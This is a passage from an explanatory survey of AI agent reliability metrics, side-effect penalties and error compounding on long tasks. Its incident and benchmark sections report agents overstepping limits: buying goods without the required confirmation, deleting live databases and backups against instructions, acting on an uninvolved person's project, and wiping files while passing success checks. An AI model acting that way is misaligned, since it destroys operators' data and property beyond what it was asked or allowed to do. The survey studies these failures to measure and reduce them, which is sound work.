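The agent that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline decide which refunds a person should check. The agent in the last row is less well calibrated but much more useful, because the airline can send every refund with a stated confidence below 50% to its staff and catch every failure. An operator who wants to divide work between an agent and people should therefore care more about discrimination than calibration.

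The Brier score also depends partly on the success rate. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.84 if that rate is 80% and 0.99 if it is 99%, although its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that language models report their own confidence poorly and that the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users have no better option. Companies that sell access to frontier models do not usually reveal their internal probabilities, training a separate predictor requires labelled data, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. Self-reports are therefore worth testing, because operators will use them. Timing is a bigger problem for agents that act, because they are asked for their confidence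 only after they have finished. A low answer can prompt the airline to review a refund, but cannot prevent the refund unless the airline holds the payment until the answer arrives.

### Safety

*Compliance*, S_comp, is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of a list of rules. For customer service, the rules include refunding the correct amount, verifying the customer's identity and cancelling only what the customer asked to cancel. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, a customer who gives her booking reference may be the account holder, but an agent that skips her identity check would also skip it for a thief who guessed the reference.

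*Harm severity*, S_harm, considers only the tasks with violations. Each gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

S_harm = 1 − the average weight.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule on five tasks out of 100, four times with low severity and once with high severity. Its compliance is 0.95, and its violations have an average severity weight of 0.4. Its harm score is 0.6, where a higher score means less harm. Multiplying the 5% chance of a violation by the average weight gives a risk of 0.02.

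The weights span quite a narrow range, so one deleted database counts only as much as four trivial violations. GPT-4o, which judges the violations, first rates each one from 0 to 10. Its instructions class exposing personal data as high severity, rated 6 to 8, but the conversion to weights treats that range as medium.

Rabanser and colleagues respond least fully to the objection about using a language model as judge. They say that the judge lets them evaluate many runs, but they list it as a limitation and plan to add safety metrics that people have validated or that need no judge. The PREreview reviewer points out that the judge's reliability is unknown. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides some evidence on how consistent such judges are. It had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the quality of agent evaluations in 40 set-ups three times, and all three runs agreed on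 76.3% of the cases. However, comparing quality is a different task from spotting a broken rule, and consistent judgements can still be wrong.

A judge's errors matter more as agents improve. If an agent breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 3% of the other tasks, the measured violation rate is about 4%, and about three-quarters of the reported violations are false. Some rules can be checked without a judge. For example, a program can compare a refund with the price the customer paid, and an airline would benefit from using such programs wherever it can.

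### Combining the metrics

Princeton University hosts a methodology page for the project that gives the overall score as a simple average:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, where the two trajectory metrics together count as one score. Robustness is the average of its three ratios. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

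Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their average score, R, because averaging could hide a rare disaster behind good scores elsewhere. They accept that leaving safety out makes R incomplete, and they want to find a sound way to include it later.

Only eight of the twelve metrics therefore affect R. The Brier score makes up a third of the total and outcome consistency a ninth. If A and B had the same scores on everything else, the gap of 0.64 in their outcome consistency would change R by only 0.07. Yet that gap determines whether the airline can hand the agent's failures to its staff or has to check every run.

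The PREreview reviewer criticises the equal weights on similar grounds. A bank cares much more about rule-breaking than about variable costs, and the paper doesn't explain how the bank should choose its own weights. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics rise and fall together, so that the average counts the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the weights are a choice and invite users to change them.

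A better solution is to keep the metrics separate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and their supervisors, recommends many of the same metrics but does not average them. Before testing starts, the bank sets a minimum for each result. An agent that misses a safety minimum does not get a reliability profile, however well it does on its tasks. A good score on one metric therefore cannot make up for a dangerous score on another, though the bank still has to decide where to set each minimum.

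*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used the metrics individually, applying outcome consistency, resource consistency, calibration and discrimination to five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent on a benchmark where accuracy was no longer informative. It reports that agents with equal accuracy can differ substantially in consistency and in how well their confidence predicts success.

Separate scores also make it easier to leave out a metric that doesn't suit the job. Consistency, for example, is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any dimension. This is reasonable for trajectory consistency, which they suggest treating as a diagnostic where flexibility is useful. It is harder to think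 of an autonomous agent that shouldn't have consistent outcomes. Even a research agent that should explore different approaches ought to reach a correct answer each time.

R is meaningful only alongside the success rate, whatever weights are used. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its runs on every task, and reports 1% confidence each time, scores 0.96 for outcome consistency and 0.99 for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues present the metrics as a complement to accuracy, but a vendor could quote R alone and give a very misleading impression.

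### Agents that act and keep memory

The twelve metrics describe how an agent behaves during a test but cover little of what happens after it makes a mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds two for systems that change their surroundings or retain memory.

*Recoverability* is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring it by the average time taken to detect a failure, the average time taken to repair it and how often attempts to undo it succeed. If the airline agent cancels the wrong booking and a monitor detects the error within a minute, the airline can probably restore the seat. If nobody notices until the next morning, another passenger may have bought it. The consistency, robustness and predictability metrics don't distinguish these cases, and the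 severity rating does so only if the judge knows what happened later.

*Governability* is whether people can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time. An agent with memory might store a customer's passport number, use it in later conversations and copy it into its notes. To meet a request for deletion, the airline has to know where the number came from and everywhere it went. Pan and colleagues therefore ask whether the system keeps such records and whether the deletion works. They also extend consistency to memory, so repeated runs must leave the correct information in memory as well as produce the correct result.

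These additions bring back part of maintainability, which Rabanser and colleagues excluded because repair depends on the infrastructure. Recoverability also depends on the infrastructure, since the same agent's mistakes may be easy to correct in one booking system and impossible to correct in another. But an airline has to choose a whole system, so it needs to know how quickly its staff could find and reverse the agent's mistakes. To measure that, it would have to test the agent with its own booking software and staff, and a benchmark that resets its database after every run does not do this.

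## The view that consequences matter more than success

An airline can tolerate many mistakes that its staff can reverse, but only a few that they cannot. Safety engineers therefore assess what harm a system can do and how likely that harm is separately from how often the system completes its task.

### Safe and reliable are different properties

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither safety nor reliability guarantees the other. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during the descent, their sensors probably gave a brief false signal, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part worked as designed. The opposite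 case is an airline agent that passes every request to staff. It is safe because it never harms a booking, but completely unreliable because it never completes a task.

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that arise when a car behaves unsafely even though all its components work as designed. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to NIST, directly compares the failures of AI agents to such hazards.

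Adding "and harm nothing" to a system's requirements makes safety part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar when they make safety one of their four dimensions. This works only for harms that somebody thought to write down. Accidents like the lander's are caused by a missing requirement, so a system can pass every test of its requirements and still crash.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

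Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who analysed the risks of nuclear plants, gave the engineers' idea of risk its standard form in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). An analyst has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario therefore has a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole list of scenarios with their values of p and x. If money is a fair measure of the consequences, the list also gives an average, like the expected cost of the bank's credit scorer:

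expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

Suppose the airline is choosing between two new agents. Agent C completes 98% of requests and acts on its best guess when a request is unclear. Agent D completes 90% and usually hands unclear requests to staff. The invented figures in the table show what would go wrong in 100,000 requests.

| What goes wrong | Cost each time | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
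| Hands the request to staff unfinished | $5 | 1,000 | 9,800 |
| Books the wrong flight, which staff then correct | $50 | 950 | 199 |
| Cancels a group booking that the airline cannot restore | $20,000 | 50 | 1 |
| All failures | | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss per request | | $10.53 | $0.79 |

C fails a fifth as often as D but costs the airline 13 times as much. Nearly all of that cost comes from the 50 group bookings, which make up one in forty of C's failures. Even this comparison favors C, because it assumes that every completed request is harmless.

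Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to likelihood multiplied by consequence, since a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can have the same product. They preferred a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. The chance of losing $5 or more is 2% with C and 10% with D, and comparing success rates amounts to comparing these two figures. The chance of losing $50 or more is 1% with C and 0.2% with D. For $20,000 or more, it is one in 2,000 with C and one in 100,000 with D. At 500 requests a day, C would cancel a group booking about every four days, and D about every 200 days.

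### Why a goal leaves everything else unprotected

A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues explained that an objective that mentions only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no value to the rest. An agent that pursues such an objective as well as it can will therefore cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

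Suppose a robot earns 50 points for crossing a room and loses one point per step. The direct route takes ten steps and knocks over a vase, while the route around the vase takes twelve. The direct route scores 40 points and the longer one 38, so the robot breaks the vase, because its score doesn't count the damage. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also holds a lamp, a cat and a wet floor, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

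Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that needs no such list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state),

where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the penalty for breaking the vase is 5, the detour wins by 38 to 35. The penalty must not be so heavy that the agent refuses to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

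### Two penalties

The first penalty, *relative reachability*, measures how many options the agent has closed off. Let R(x→y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, a little less for each step it would need, and 0 if it can never get there. For a current state c and a baseline state b,

d(c; b) = the average over all states s of max(R(b→s) − R(c→s), 0).

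In a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, breaking one vase makes half of the possible states permanently unreachable, and breaking both makes three-quarters unreachable. Ignoring the small effect of extra steps, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

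The second penalty comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under extra goal i after taking action a in state s, then

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all extra goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

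The designer divides this sum by the total reward available after doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the resulting penalty from the task reward. The extra goals can be random. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the ones its designer forgot to mention. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

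Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor choice gives the agent new reasons to misbehave. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares:

- **The starting state.** In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, both penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating it would change the world irreversibly.
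- **The world as it would be if the agent had never acted.** Here the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. With most versions of the two penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which brought the world back to the baseline.
- **The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This *stepwise inaction* baseline removed both problems, as long as the penalty also looked ahead to delayed effects.

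The third baseline also has a flaw. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Spilling the passenger's coffee is no worse than that crash, so the car isn't penalized for it.

Turner and his co-authors tested their method in five gridworlds, and it avoided the side effect in all of them. An agent without a penalty failed in three, and the original version of relative reachability failed in two. In the gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner, as few as five random goals were enough to avoid the side effect. But a version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test.

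In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later trained agents in a much larger world, the game SafeLife, which has billions of states and patterns of living cells that are easy to disturb. The penalized agent had a single extra goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. It caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent without the penalty, depending on the task, and usually earned about as much reward. When the researchers made λ too large, the agent stopped moving.

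These results are encouraging for game-playing programs but hard to apply to language-model agents. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider infeasible beyond gridworlds. A database with 100 yes-or-no fields has about 10³⁰ states. Attainable utility preservation avoids these comparisons but needs a good estimate of Qᵢ for every extra goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, try to solve this by replacing those estimates with scores from other models and simple checks, and by adjusting the penalty's weight while the agent works.

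It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means in the middle of a customer conversation. Some of the worst side effects barely change what the agent can do next. For example, the airline's agent could send a passport number to a stranger without changing the booking database.

### Four incidents

Language-model agents have caused side effects in real use. In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him to confirm the purchase, as it was supposed to do. A grader that checked only whether the agent had found eggs for delivery would have recorded a success.

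In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although its instructions forbade this. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the loss at more than 1,200 records. Coding benchmarks usually test whether the program works. Such a test would have passed this run if the program worked, despite the deletion. Otherwise it would have counted the run as one failure, the same as a run that failed because of a misspelt variable name.

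PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, suffered a similar loss in 2026 when an AI agent deleted its production database and the database's backups. The agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). Someone testing the agent on the staging task would have had no reason to check production.

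The fourth incident happened in July 2026, during a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent acted against a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The institute says no harm resulted. A score for reaching the goal would not have distinguished an attack on a practice target from one on an uninvolved person's project.

These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many similar runs ended harmlessly.

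### Counting what agents change

To measure how common side effects are, researchers define in advance what each task permits, then check whether the agent did anything outside those limits. This avoids the mathematics of reachability, but someone has to set the limits for every task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with each model attempting each task once. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

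That last figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one, so any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. The goal check passes automatically on these tasks. Even on the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs (about one in 24) included an unauthorised change. This is a better estimate for clear requests.

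Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they cause side effects. In the same results, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much wider gap for coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench*. They started with 200 ordinary shell-script tasks and had a model reword each one slightly until an agent completed it while also doing some specific harm. They kept the best 150 of the 1,046 results. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run again without adding the same text twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. Four stronger models that were not used to build the test completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing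 the harm.

Because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already led an agent to do harm, these rates do not describe everyday work. Human reviewers also rejected 16% of a sample of 25 tasks as invalid. But the results show that stronger models often do harm in situations that researchers found with weaker ones, which is evidence against waiting for more capable models to solve the problem.

Qu and colleagues tested agents on 500 harmless-looking scenarios in about 7,500 runs. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted every file, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The run still passed the success check because the junk was gone. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) looked for the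 same behaviour in 10,000 runs and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents take more care when more is at stake. They wrote 69 kinds of maintenance task for software systems and worded each in 32 ways. Some wordings placed the action on a contained system, and others on a shared production system where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on the contained system and 64.0% on the shared one, so the higher stakes barely changed how often they acted.

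Vague descriptions of the target caused the most harm. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the request named the exact object to change, but only 8.6% of the time when the request gave a loose description such as "the old one". The models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be more careful.

Most of these counts come from programs that apply fixed rules, and AI judges do not yet look like a good substitute. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in recordings of agents at work. GPT-5.5, the best at spotting side effects, correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of harmful side effects. It may have flagged some of the other side effects as a different kind of mistake. Even so, the result adds to doubts about harm scores that depend on a model's judgement.

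### Who decides what is severe

One objection is that severity depends on opinion and circumstance. A lost seat can ruin one passenger's holiday and barely bother another, and deleting a database is trivial on a test server but disastrous on a live one. The success rate appears more objective because a program can check whether the task is done.

But a success rate also involves a judgement about severity, and one that few airlines would make, because it treats all failures as equally bad and ignores the side effects of successful runs.

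People also agree more than the objection suggests, at least about whether an action was out of bounds. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged a sample of changes without knowing the program's verdicts. Their judgment matched the program's on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they reached no clear majority on some others. Chen and colleagues found only moderate agreement about whether a whole test task was valid, with a score of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The measured violation rate also depends on which rules are used. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible to people outside the organisation count as violations, but the large differences between models remain.

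This evidence concerns whether an agent's actions were authorised, which is easier to judge than how severe they were. An unrequested comment on a support ticket and a confidential email to the wrong customer are both unauthorised, and the benchmark counts each as one violation. None of these studies estimates how much harm its violations would cause, so the research has so far measured only part of what the safety engineers ask for.

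The objection is right that a failure's severity depends on the deployment. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing issue trackers, and in 59.8% on tasks that control live deployments and web traffic. In its response, Princeton University recommends stricter thresholds for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Since no single severity score would suit every customer, a developer can instead publish how often its agent makes unrequested changes, irreversible changes and changes visible to outsiders, and each customer can judge how serious each type is.

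Estimates of those costs can be rough. In the airline example, agent D is the better choice if an unrecoverable group booking costs more than about $132, so the airline's estimate of $20,000 could be ten times too high without changing the decision.

Putting a cost on harm also guards against the opposite mistake of rewarding an agent for doing nothing. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the models reached the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. Suppose the airline's agent makes an unauthorised change in 15 of every 100 runs. Confirmation prevents 60% of these changes, or nine, but leaves staff with 15 more requests to handle, which cost $75 at $5 each. Confirmation then saves money if an unauthorised change costs more than about $8 on average.

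Likelihoods are harder to estimate than costs. The choice between C and D depends mostly on whether an agent cancels 50 group bookings in 100,000 requests or only one. In a test of a few hundred requests, the airline would probably see no such cancellations from either agent.

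## Whether small errors compound over long tasks

An airline that can't wait to observe a rare failure might estimate its frequency from an easier measurement, for example how often the agent gets a single step wrong. Changing a flight can take thirty actions, so even a low error rate per step could spoil many bookings. Whether it does depends on what happens after an error, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about that from the same data.

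### The simplest model

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then

success over n steps = p^n.

Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the agent can complete at that rate:

longest task = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
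|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models are fundamentally flawed. They produce text one piece at a time, and if each piece has some chance of making the answer wrong, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. By the same reasoning, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete only 74% of bookings that take thirty actions.

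*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the longest task the agent can complete about ten times longer. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length. Starting from 99%, a developer can therefore keep doubling it with gains of half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth.

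The arithmetic is right in both arguments, but the last column of the table is the relevant one for an operator who needs 99% success. Whatever the value of p, the task length at 99% success is about a seventieth of the length at 50%. For example, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps can complete only ten with 99% reliability.

All of this depends on the three assumptions, and real agents break each of them.

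### When the agent catches its own errors

If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is

(1 − p) × (1 − c).

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps contain an error that survives. Its success rate over 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% without corrections, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. Some work consists largely of such repairs. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Nobody expects every step of that work to be right the first time. However, catching an error helps only if the agent can still undo it.

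Current agents miss many of their own errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies models' mistakes in long data-analysis sessions. Errors specific to long work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common were cascade errors, in which the agent does the current step correctly but builds on a wrong result from an earlier one.

How well an agent recovers also depends on how it chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked whichever next action looked best rarely recovered from an early mistake, even in environments with no randomness. Agents that chose by comparing whole sequences of future actions recovered consistently, no matter when they made their first error.

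The simple model also predicts that success declines steadily as tasks get longer, but some long tasks don't follow this pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely got out. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's memory was.

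### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep following a simple instruction.

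When they answered without reasoning first, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of attempts would have been free of mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy per turn therefore fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when all the previous answers were correct, so length did some harm. It fell further as the share of errors increased.

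They call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when the preceding text contained mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to succeed at tasks, not just to continue a text. Another is that the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they reason afresh on the next turn. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models without reasoning, which gives the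 second explanation some support.

The researchers also asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's steps were independent, it made roughly one error per 10,000 steps. The difficulty of each step also matters a lot. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a counter that the model wrote down at every step and only had to increase by one. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

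Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% after seeing a single wrong solution, although its family had appeared immune in the running-total test. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same set, but lost about six points on two others. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

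In the running-total task, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues told theirs to study the wrong solution. An agent at work is usually in the second situation, because it has to reread the code, notes or messages it has already written.

A model that usually solves a problem may still fail it when the conversation contains earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved the same problems with and without such mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two success rates had a correlation of 0.73 across problems, so it mostly did well on the same problems in both conditions. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

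A step can be harder in a longer task even if the agent has made no mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. The first 24 calculations were identical in a 24-step and a 48-step version. With reasoning on, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A follow-up traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

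So p varies with the length of the task as well as with the model and the type of step. A tester who measures it on short tasks and raises it to the power n will probably overestimate success on long ones. Zhao also found a partial remedy. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. An operator can do the same by dividing a long job into shorter ones, provided something checks the result at each handover.

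### Voting on each step

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models solving the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has effectively no chance of finishing without an error.

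Their system made a separate call to the model for each move. The model saw the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The system kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the votes are independent, and the right answer has only one wrong competitor, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

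If p is 99.9% and the required lead is three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing all million moves is about 99.9%. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often a sign that the model had gone wrong. It solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

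An agent that acts in the world can use this method too, because the copies can vote on a proposed action before the system carries it out. For example, three copies can each propose the same refund, but the airline pays it only once.

The method requires somebody to divide the task into small steps in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy. It also requires the model to be right more often than wrong on every step. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%.

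In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps when they tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. Errors were rare on most moves, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle at each size.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
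| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle and never solved the 255-move one, so the number of moves can't be why it failed. An average error rate doesn't show whether a model always fails at the same move. Suppose a model is perfect on 254 moves and always wrong on one. Its average accuracy is 99.6%, so p^n predicts a 37% chance of finishing, but its real chance is zero.

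LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, first takes several independent answers for each move. If they disagree, the model plays out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the results. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. If the first answers agree, LEAD accepts them without looking ahead, so it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Different models found different moves hard, so a mixture of models might catch some of these errors.

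### Half-lives and falling hazards

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into steps, so other researchers have looked for the pattern of failure in METR's time-horizon data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed a tool from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. A *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, just as a radioactive material decays:

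success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. This is p^n again, with human minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord's model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from failures.

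METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so under a constant hazard they should have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

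In January 2026, Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve, which engineers often use for equipment failures, is

success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ stretches the curve to longer or shorter tasks, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes with time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1, and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

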